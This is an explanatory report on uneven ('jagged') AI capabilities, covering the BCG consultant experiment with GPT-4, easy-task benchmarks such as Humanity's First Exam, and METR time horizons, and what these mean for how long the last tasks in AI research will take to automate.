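# Uneven AI capabilities and how long the last tasks will take to automate

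## What uneven AI capability is, and why it bears on the last tasks to be automated

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's abilities compared with human ability. A jagged system can do some tasks that nearly everyone fails at, but fails at others that nearly everyone finds easy. Forecasters care about this because a system with weak spots may be unable to do a whole job. The job they argue about most is AI research, because AI systems that could do all of it could then improve themselves.

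The contrast is currently very wide. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, the company's AI model (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two months earlier, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

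*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Alpöge's proof, contains 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It includes only questions that three people, working separately, all answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, solved 27.5% of the counting questions, even though one right answer in three tries was enough. This shows that ordinary adults can count the objects in some pictures where a leading model cannot. It doesn't show how often the model miscounts in ordinary use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy. *CountVideoBench* (2026) compares people and models directly on video. Twenty volunteers counted the objects exactly right 90.8% of the time and the best models 26.9%, from the same ten frames. The volunteers had no time limit, and the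 models were older ones.

AI models do well on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions that depend on whether objects lie within a given distance, while people correctly answered 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models saw different subsets of the questions. Capability varies even within vision, so "good at maths, bad at pictures" is too coarse a description.

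### Profiles, ceilings and floors

A single score hides this unevenness. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% overall on Su and colleagues' picture questions, but 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination and 31.7% on the category that includes counting. A capability profile lists a system's performance separately for each task or domain. How jagged the profile looks depends partly on how finely someone divides the tasks. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that too few categories conceal the peaks and dips, while too many make the profile unwieldy.

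The ceiling of a system is the hardest tasks it can sometimes do. Its floor is the easy tasks that people can rely on it to do every time. One success in several tries is enough to establish something about the ceiling, whereas one failure in several tries counts against the floor. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, built a test of the floor from questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models get nearly all of these right on a single try. They slip more often when they have to be right on every repeat and on close variants of the same question. (Morris and colleagues use "floor" more broadly, for the general level a system reaches across all its skills.)

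Even the average adult is better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues count a system as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, whatever its overall level. A system that fell short of people by the same margin at everything would count as smooth, even if it were useless. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. An exam result is therefore better evidence of a graduate's related skills than of a model's.

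The residual tail of a job is the set of tasks that humans still do after machines have taken on most of the job, together with the time until machines take on the last of those tasks.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers reach adult level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult or impossible. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which has shaped the sensory and motor parts of the brain for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On his account, reasoning is not especially hard in itself, but people are bad at it.

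A decade later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) described human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In that picture, computers' potential spreads evenly over the whole terrain, so the unevenness is in human competence.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but AI researchers mostly attend to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They tend to leave out tasks like tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. Among the remaining tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are inversely related more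 or less by construction. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until object recognition improved sharply around 2012.

This criticism also applies to the newer tests. Su and colleagues removed questions that models answered easily, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed. Tests built this way can show that odd failures exist, but not what share of all tasks those failures make up.

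The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when a field experiment with consultants introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks AI can do and tasks that seem about as difficult but that it can't do. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a word-history post to a linguistics mailing list, reproduces his message and suggests that the 2023 study inspired it. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy as judging both the successes and the failures by human standards and adding that it is not always obvious which tasks a model will do well and which it will do badly.

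That addition separates jaggedness from Moravec's paradox. If the paradox held, tasks would be automated in order from hardest to easiest for people, with folding laundry near the end. Jaggedness implies no such order, so it does not by itself put research among the last tasks. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) argues that research may not belong there. AI has steadily caught up on skills that evolution plausibly rewarded, such as recognising faces and producing language, and scientific judgement may be another. Coey suggests that selling business software may be automated later than research.

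### The argument for a slow finish

The case for a long residual tail in AI research has parts that usually circulate separately. Joined up, they make this argument:

1. The capability profiles of AI systems are uneven.
2. The unevenness persists as the systems improve.
3. AI research needs tasks from the weak parts of the profile.
4. The tasks that machines cannot yet do limit the speed of the research as a whole.

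So the last tasks in AI research will pass to machines slowly.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI capabilities are uneven. The consultant experiment and the tests made up of easy tasks are both relevant evidence. The selection problem that Narayanan describes raises doubts about how large the unevenness is, more than about whether it exists.

The persistence of this unevenness is harder to establish, because it is partly a claim about the future. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, defends the claim in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Training works best where a program can score the answer, and many tasks can't be scored this way. Some work also depends on knowledge that nobody can paste into a model. Toner's example is a colleague who manages grants through several clumsy university portals with partly outdated guidance, and who has to know which person to ask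 for an exception. Comparisons of successive model generations, and of the length of task that AI can complete in different domains, show whether the gaps have lasted so far. Training experiments provide evidence about whether the causes of those gaps will last.

The premise about AI research deserves more attention. A model that miscounts eggs could still be a good AI researcher, because most of the work is text and code. Its weaknesses matter if they affect skills that research needs, perhaps choosing which question to pursue or noticing that a result is too good to be true. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in machine-learning research. A model strong in software could relieve that bottleneck even if its research ideas stayed mediocre. Records of AI at work in laboratories are better evidence of research ability than picture puzzles.

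The usual argument for the claim about speed is that a system works only as well as its worst component. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, makes this argument in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He gives the example of researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. These leftover tasks limited the speed, yet the job took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years. How much a small amount of remaining human work slows the whole job depends on its share of the work, and a standard speedup formula gives the exact relationship.

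Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish when the last tasks will be automated, or that it will happen slowly. That depends on how fast AI improves in its weak areas, and none of the premises specifies a rate. Toner notes that persistent jaggedness is compatible with AI that eventually beats people at most or all things, and with great disruption in the short run.

### The rival view: the last tasks fall close together

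People can accept that today's AI capabilities are uneven and still expect the last tasks to be automated soon after the rest. Mollick reports one such argument from the writer Tomas Pueyo. Human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability grows quickly, so a system can remain worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still become better at it than any person. Coey argues that if a system's skills are very uneven, most of them will be far beyond ours by the time its worst skill matches ours, so anyone who tracks only the worst skill will recognize the progress late.

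Mollick is not persuaded by Pueyo's picture, and suspects that some human abilities, such as lasting memory, may remain beyond AI for longer than researchers expect. But Mollick also describes a mechanism that supports Pueyo's view. AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, and one weakness can block many tasks at once. Poor image generation kept models from making good slides long after they could summarise the material, and when the images improved, a group of uses became possible together. Tasks will tend to be automated at about the same time if they are held up by the same missing skill, but not necessarily if each is held up by a different one, and a list of current failures does not show which is the case.

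A bolder version holds that weak spots will last only until AI can automate AI research, and that AI will then fix the rest. Toner thinks people who hold this view might be right, and Morris and colleagues, who expect jaggedness to endure, accept that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own deficits. But if research needs the skills that machines lack, machines cannot do all the research that would supply those skills. In that case, the prediction holds only if partly automated research, with people still covering the gaps, is already fast enough to close them soon. That may be true, but it depends on quantities that a picture of a jagged line does not show.

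### Three questions that often get confused

Much of the disagreement arises because some people are asking whether AI capabilities are uneven, others whether they are becoming more even, and others whether the weakest ones fall short of what a given piece of work requires.

How uneven a system's skills are doesn't determine whether it can do a whole job. Suppose a job has two tasks, each requiring a skill of 10 on the same scale. A system that scores 14 on the first and 6 on the second can do only the first. If its successor scores 20 and 12, the gap is still 8 points, but the system can now do the whole job. If the successor instead scores 14 and 9, the gap shrinks to 5 points, but a person still has to do the second task.

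Testing AI once on easy tasks can show only whether its capabilities are uneven. To learn whether they are becoming more even, researchers have to give the same tasks to successive models and measure the spread in performance. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index for this. Neither kind of test shows what the work requires, which varies from task to task. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one correct attempt, and Lean will reject the faulty ones, so an AI whose best attempts are good can be enough even if its worst are poor. But an AI agent that runs a week of experiments unattended has to get each step right or notice when it has made a mistake.

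## The field experiment with consultants that named the jagged frontier

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name took place in May and June 2023 with 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of its consultants who do not manage others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 made these consultants faster and better at one exercise but more often wrong at another, which BCG staff had designed to be about as complex. The article appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Most people know the results from the working paper of the same title (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), and one of its headline figures has since changed.

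### The two exercises

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two exercises and, separately, to work with or without AI. For each exercise, one group had no AI, a second had GPT-4 in a chat tool that recorded every prompt and reply, and a third had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI, so that the researchers could measure each person's starting ability. The consultants had a reason to try, because honest effort counted towards their bonuses and supervisors heard about the top performers.

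In the product exercise, 385 consultants imagined that they worked for a footwear company and had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. They had to think up at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, choose the best, describe a prototype and name it. Later questions covered market segments, slogans, a focus group and a press release. The researchers made the last one, an outline for a 2,500-word magazine article, long so that fast workers would stay busy until time ran out. They had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 produced good answers to the exercise with simple prompts. They call such tasks "inside the frontier".

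The other 373 consultants did a business case in which they advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with men's, women's and children's brands. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words on which brand to invest in to raise revenue, and what to do with it. They worked from notes on interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its numbers meant and pointed to a different brand. BCG uses cases of this kind in its job interviews. The researchers went through several versions before settling on one that GPT-4 would get wrong even with the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews in the prompt. "Outside the frontier" refers to this case.

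The researchers registered their outcome measures and main analyses in advance, which protects against choosing a favorable outcome afterwards. But the registration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail, and the researchers classified tasks as inside or outside the frontier based on pretests that only they saw. BCG collected the data and passed it to them, and three of the nine authors worked there at the time.

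| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product exercise** (consultants) | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Average quality of answers, 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** (consultants) | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
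| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### Gains on the product exercise

People often quote this half of the experiment as showing that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The first figure is a relative increase. Consultants with AI completed about 92% of the questions and those without it 82%, a difference of slightly under two questions each. The speed figure is the average reduction in the time taken to reach question 18. It does not measure time saved on the whole job, because everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes.

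Only the quality figure changed between the working paper and the journal article. In the working paper, where two people graded each answer, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found gains of 38% without the prompting instruction and 42.5% with it. In the journal article, where three people graded each answer, the gains were 29.9% and 33.9%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the published version and so gives about 32%.

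Percentages like these depend heavily on how harshly graders mark the unaided work. The business students who graded the answers gave consultants without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers. It gave the same consultants 7.1, and by its marks AI raised quality by only 17% to 19%. Design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 questions, and their marks imply a gain of 36% to 39%. When designers rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately, the gain was 12% to 14%. GPT-4 clearly helped, but "40% better" is too precise a summary of the gain.

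Weaker consultants seem to have gained most. According to Harvard Business School, consultants with AI who had scored in the bottom half on the first exercise, which was about inventing a drink, beat their own earlier scores by 31% on a different exercise. The top half improved by 11%. Some of the low scorers probably just had a bad first round and would have improved without AI.

### Why GPT-4 made people worse at the business case

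Without AI, 109 of 129 consultants chose the correct brand. With GPT-4 alone, 84 of 119 did, and 75 of 125 did with GPT-4 and the prompting instruction. Accuracy was 84.5% without AI and 65% across the two AI groups combined, a drop of 19 percentage points. The abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is 23%.

The consultants with AI had the same spreadsheet and interviews as everyone else, and they were free to ignore the chat tool. Most people in their position could solve the case unaided. According to the researchers, GPT-4 handled the figures competently but missed the clue in the interviews, and too many consultants adopted its conclusion instead of working through the material themselves. The timings fit this explanation. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 18% sooner than those without it. Those who also had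 the instruction finished 30% sooner and were the least accurate.

Oddly, the group that had lessons in using GPT-4 did worse than the group that used it without lessons. The difference is only weakly significant (a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10), so it may be chance. If it is real, the lessons may have made people trust GPT-4 more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

The direct evidence of copying comes from the product exercise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each answer submitted there with the most similar reply GPT-4 had given the consultant. They counted the character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a verbatim copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could get by changing a few words of a reply. Consultants who had received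 the instruction copied more. Copying also went with better marks, so it was a sensible way to work on the product exercise. In the business case, copying would produce the wrong brand. But the researchers don't report a copying score for that case, so over-reliance there is a good inference rather than a measured result.

GPT-4 also made the errors harder to spot. Graders who did not know the correct brand scored each note on how coherent and persuasive it was, and they preferred the notes from consultants with AI, whether or not those notes recommended the right brand. By the article's estimates, wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10 and correct notes written without AI scored about 6, so a manager who judged them by how well they were argued would often have picked the wrong advice.

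### What a single case can establish

The experiment is good evidence that professionals cannot easily tell which tasks an AI system will handle well. Senior BCG staff who had once done the participants' job designed both exercises to be realistic and comparably complex. Participants using GPT-4 did better on one and worse on the other. However, the claim that the two were equally hard rests on the designers' judgement. Graders marked one on a ten-point scale and the other as right or wrong, so the scores cannot confirm it.

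The contrast within the business case is more convincing. Consultants chose a brand and argued for it in a single note, and GPT-4 improved the argument but made the choice worse. Both effects occurred with the same people within the same hour, on work close to what they do every day.

The experiment cannot show how common such cases are. The researchers went looking for a task that GPT-4 would fail, so finding one is weak evidence about consulting work in general. Narayanan raises the same selection problem about Moravec's paradox, though here the researchers selected openly and for a good reason. In the working paper they add that the search was difficult because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable. That suggests such tasks were already fairly rare among exercises of this type in 2023, but the researchers did not measure how rare. With 373 participants, the estimate for the Kleding case is reasonably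 precise, but it is still only one case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as an inherent limitation.

The researchers' frontier also differs from the capability profile of an AI system. It separates tasks where AI assistance improves people's performance from tasks where it worsens it. A model can fail at a task without harming anyone's work if its users notice the failure. It can also help someone with a task that it could not finish alone. In the Kleding case, 65% of the consultants with AI chose the correct brand, even though the researchers had built the case to mislead GPT-4. The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 answered the case by itself.

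The argument about the last tasks in AI research concerns what machines can do without people, but the 19-point drop combines a weakness in the model with the consultants' misplaced trust in it. The drop could shrink if the consultants used the same model more carefully, or disappear if the model improved, even if they remained just as credulous.

### Newer models

All the participants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Kleding case with a later model. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI capabilities were uneven in 2023, but we cannot infer from it whether the unevenness has persisted.

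*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar later test, though it had no human participants. It gave AI models 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. Karim Lakhani, a co-author, also worked on the consultant experiment. Another AI model marked each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's own solution, and human annotators checked a sample of the marking. GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model the consultants used, earned 63.9% of the marks. GPT-5.4, released about two years later, earned 87.2%. Scores rose by 29 percentage points on numerical questions and 21 on the others, so the models got better at both handling figures and reading the surrounding story.

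With gains that large, GPT-4's successors can probably solve many cases that GPT-4 would have failed. The Kleding case may well be one of them, but the scores don't establish that, because a model can earn most of the marks on a case and still miss the one detail that decides it. Patel and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 satisfied every item on the checklist for 47.6% of questions, up from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. This stricter score is too harsh, since some of the missed items must have been minor.

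Of the researchers' categories of work, the models did worst at identifying business opportunities, which is close to the task in the Kleding case. Three leading models averaged 70.9% on these questions, compared with well over 80% on all the questions. But only four questions are in this category, so the gap could easily come from which cases the researchers happened to have.

Progress on the benchmark has also slowed. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model that Anthropic released near the end of the study, scored 88.0%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 88.4%. Patel and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a model for software engineering does not necessarily make it better at business analysis. If so, jaggedness has lasted into 2026, but the scoring method may also explain the result. The checklists measure agreement with one instructor's solution, and a good answer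 to an open-ended question may leave out some of the points in that solution. Models that already score 88% may therefore have little room to improve, whatever their training.

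## Tests made of tasks that people find easy

The Kleding case was a single task, and the consultants could overrule GPT-4. Tests made of easy tasks put hundreds of questions to many models, with no person helping to answer them. An ordinary benchmark shows how far the best models have progressed, using questions hard enough that most models fail some of them. Tests made of easy tasks use questions that most adults can answer, so researchers expect correct answers and learn from the errors.

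The scoring can differ too. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. Pass@4 is the share it gets right at least once in four tries, which gives some indication of what it can do at best. Pass^4 is the share it gets right all four times, which gives some indication of what it can do reliably. If a model has a 96% chance of answering each question correctly and its tries are independent, its pass@4 is practically 100%, because it will almost never miss four times in a row. Its pass^4 is only about 85% (0.96⁴).

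### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues started from AI errors widely shared on social media, identified the narrow skills behind them, and wrote new questions for each skill. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has a starting question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, without web search or code.

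The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but got credit for an average of only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and credit for 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

The leaders' family scores are higher than they would be if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time would get through 16 independent tries without an error only 61% of the time. The leaders scored 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, and they answer the rest almost perfectly.

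People make mistakes on these questions too. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the exam includes only starting questions that at least three of four raters got right. The best models score higher than that on a single attempt, though the comparison is rough because the raters' figure seems to cover only the starting questions. It is hard to argue from this exam that leading models are worse than people at easy questions in general. Their errors stand out mainly because they do so well at mathematics and programming.

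Most of the errors involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The two largest kinds of error are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures account for so many errors partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but a prompt with an image was also about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without.

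### Unstated facts and clock faces

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models. Their benchmark, built by the companies Scale AI and Elorian, has 522 questions about things that a picture or short video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car will fit between two parked sedans or why somebody stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, which is too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to count as a real lead.

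GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the images, so it wasn't guessing the answers from the wording. Models did worst on questions about people's motives, roles and relationships, averaging 24.4% on those and 34.1% across the other categories. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answers. When Guo and colleagues had models from two other companies regrade a sample of the results, the judges agreed more than 95% of the time.

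Reading an analog clock is a narrower skill, and the gap between models and people is smaller. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives scores from ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in September 2026, got 66.7% right, compared with 90.7% for people. A year earlier, when the test came out, the best model got 13.3%.

ClockBench tests more than reading the time on an ordinary clock. According to its *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, some clocks show an impossible time, which the model has to spot, and some also show the date. Other questions cover time zones and where a hand would point after a given rotation. The choice of clocks greatly affects the score. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 54.8% on an earlier set of dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. It scored 5% on ClockBench, so neither result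 is a general measure of how well it reads dials.

### More reasoning helps less with pictures

Many current models reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how long. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so too little reasoning may not explain why models fail at easy visual tasks.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of effort on three models in each of their 11 subdomains. Raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to maximum effort improved its score in ten subdomains and raised its simple average across all 11 by about 9 points. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average gain was around 1 point or less, and scores fell in several subdomains. Guo and colleagues emphasize a 14-point drop when GPT-6 Astra went from high to extra-high effort on questions about what had happened before a scene.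 Some of that drop may be noise, because a subdomain has only about 47 questions on average. Even with the 9-point gain, GPT-6 Astra remains about 40 points behind people.

Errors of logic caused only 5% of the failures that Guo and colleagues sorted by cause. In 53%, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or which way it faced, and in 41%, it failed to infer something that the image only implied.

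In older ClockBench results, the chat version of GPT-5 got 32.8% and the version set to reason at length got 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL got 39.4% without extended reasoning and 14.4% with it. The versions in each pair probably differ in training as well as thinking time, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Long reasoning can't be a permanent handicap, because the September 2026 leader ran at its "Max" setting.

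Looking at the picture again seems to help more than thinking longer. Guo and colleagues ran some of the models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model use tools and work in many steps. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, though it took a median of 72 steps per question. GPT-6 Astra, which started much higher, gained less and reached 59.3%.

### How common the failures are

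None of these scores measures how often AI fails at easy tasks. Humanity's First Exam is the clearest case, because some model had already got each of its starting questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times, and a question passed this filter if even one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that each model gets right 97% of the time would still pass nearly half the time by chance. Kelly and colleagues also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd coming from such a capable system.

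Measuring how often models fail at easy tasks would require the questions that the filter removed. The true failure rate is almost certainly lower than the rate on the exam, but the exam doesn't show how much lower. The five models used for filtering date from spring 2026 or earlier, which makes the high scores in November less surprising, since newer models could answer some of the questions that the older ones got wrong.

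Builders of difficult tests also choose questions that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, left out any question that leading models could answer. A University of Sydney (2026) article attributes the low first scores to this rule. Models' scores then rose 30 percentage points in a year, according to Stanford HAI. A low score on such a test reflects what models could do at the time and, in part, how the builders chose the questions.

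The objection is weaker for Humanity's Sixth Sense. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and human reviewers cut them to 522 over three rounds, mostly by dropping questions that were ambiguous or tested only eyesight. Guo and colleagues describe no step that removed questions because models got them right, so the 40-point gap isn't just the result of collecting model failures.

Reviewers admitted a question to the test only if they all agreed on the answer, which biases the human score upward. That is reasonable in a test of what people find obvious, but the human score of 93.1% doesn't measure how well people read everyday scenes in general. Nobody knows how often such questions come up at work.

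### Whether rare failures add up

A common reply is that even rare failures matter, because real work consists of long sequences of steps. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. The arithmetic is correct. If every step has that accuracy and one error ruins the job, the chance of success falls below half after 17 steps at 96%, or 35 steps at 98%.

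But by the same arithmetic, a person with the raters' score of 90.8% would have less than an even chance of getting through eight steps. People manage much longer jobs because most steps are easier than the exam's questions and because they notice mistakes and go back, neither of which the calculation includes.

Suppose a job has 100 steps. Five of them use a skill at which the model is 97% reliable, and it never fails at the rest. The model would then finish the job without an error 86% of the time. If all 100 steps used that skill, the figure would be 5%. We can't determine from the exam which case is closer to AI research, because it doesn't measure how often research requires the skills the model is weak at.

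Whether the model can catch its own errors matters just as much. Running code exposes many programming mistakes, but a model that misreads a picture often gets no such warning. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests how well models read scientific images, includes a question about the molecular weight of one protein spot on a gel. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times while working on it, drew reference lines, and still gave the wrong range. It seems to have measured from the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it, and to have repeated that mistake when it checked its work.

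The reply holds for jobs that often depend on a weak skill and give the model no way to detect an error, but the general claim that a 3% error rate rules out long work is weak.

### Missing abilities and unreliable ones

A model may fail because it can't do a task, or because it can but doesn't do it every time. If its wrong answers vary, users can ask several times and take the most common answer. That won't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

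The leading models' failures on Humanity's First Exam look mostly like unreliable use of an ability they have. Kelly and colleagues report that all of the top five scored 100% on the looser family measure, which credits a model for succeeding at least once in a family. In the families they failed on the stricter measure, these models were wrong only about one time in five, judging from their overall error rate. But a model could have that average and still get one variant wrong nearly every time. The looser measure can also credit a model with an ability it lacks. A model that can't count the mugs in a picture and picks at random from three, four and five will give the right number at least once in four tries 80% of the time.

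Failures on Humanity's Sixth Sense are more systematic. Guo and colleagues found that where five or more models failed the same question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Independent errors would not agree this often, so asking a second model would often yield the same mistake. Models recovered many missed details when they could inspect the image again, which suggests they already had some of the ability. But they did not get better at judging depth, and the number of errors in which a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space only went from 102 to 101. Judging depth from a flat image is therefore the best candidate in these results for an ability that current models lack.

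A low score can also come from the way researchers run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Its low first scores were therefore not evidence of a missing ability. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% with a similar setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

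The scientific images are not easy tasks, but they are closer to what researchers do, and they allow a direct comparison. Artificial Analysis gave each model three tries at 161 questions, with tools for inspecting the images. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once. GPT-6 Astra was right all three times on 63% and Kimi on 45%. Kimi's main problem is consistency, because it solved about 30% of the questions on some tries but not others. GPT-6 Astra did so on only about 12% and failed about 25% every time, so making it perfectly consistent would fix less than half of its failures.

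## How long a task AI can complete in different domains

Scores from different tests don't share a scale, so they can't show whether leading models are further behind people at interpreting everyday scenes or at reading clocks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time people take to do a task as a common unit. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

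With a common unit, researchers can test whether AI is further behind at clicking through websites than at programming, and whether the gap is growing. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. People typically make about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each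 task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is its time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of t, going from 10 minutes to 20 is the same step as going from one hour to two.

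The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. β averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, which makes that factor about 1.8. With that slope, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes. If β is close to zero, the system does about as well on long tasks as on short ones, so its horizon means very little.

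A 50% horizon is therefore a better guide to the longest tasks a system can sometimes complete than to those it can complete reliably. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, extended the early curves to 99% success and got a horizon of less than a minute for a system whose 50% horizon was about an hour, though there were too few data to support the curve at that end. In a list of the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors at METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

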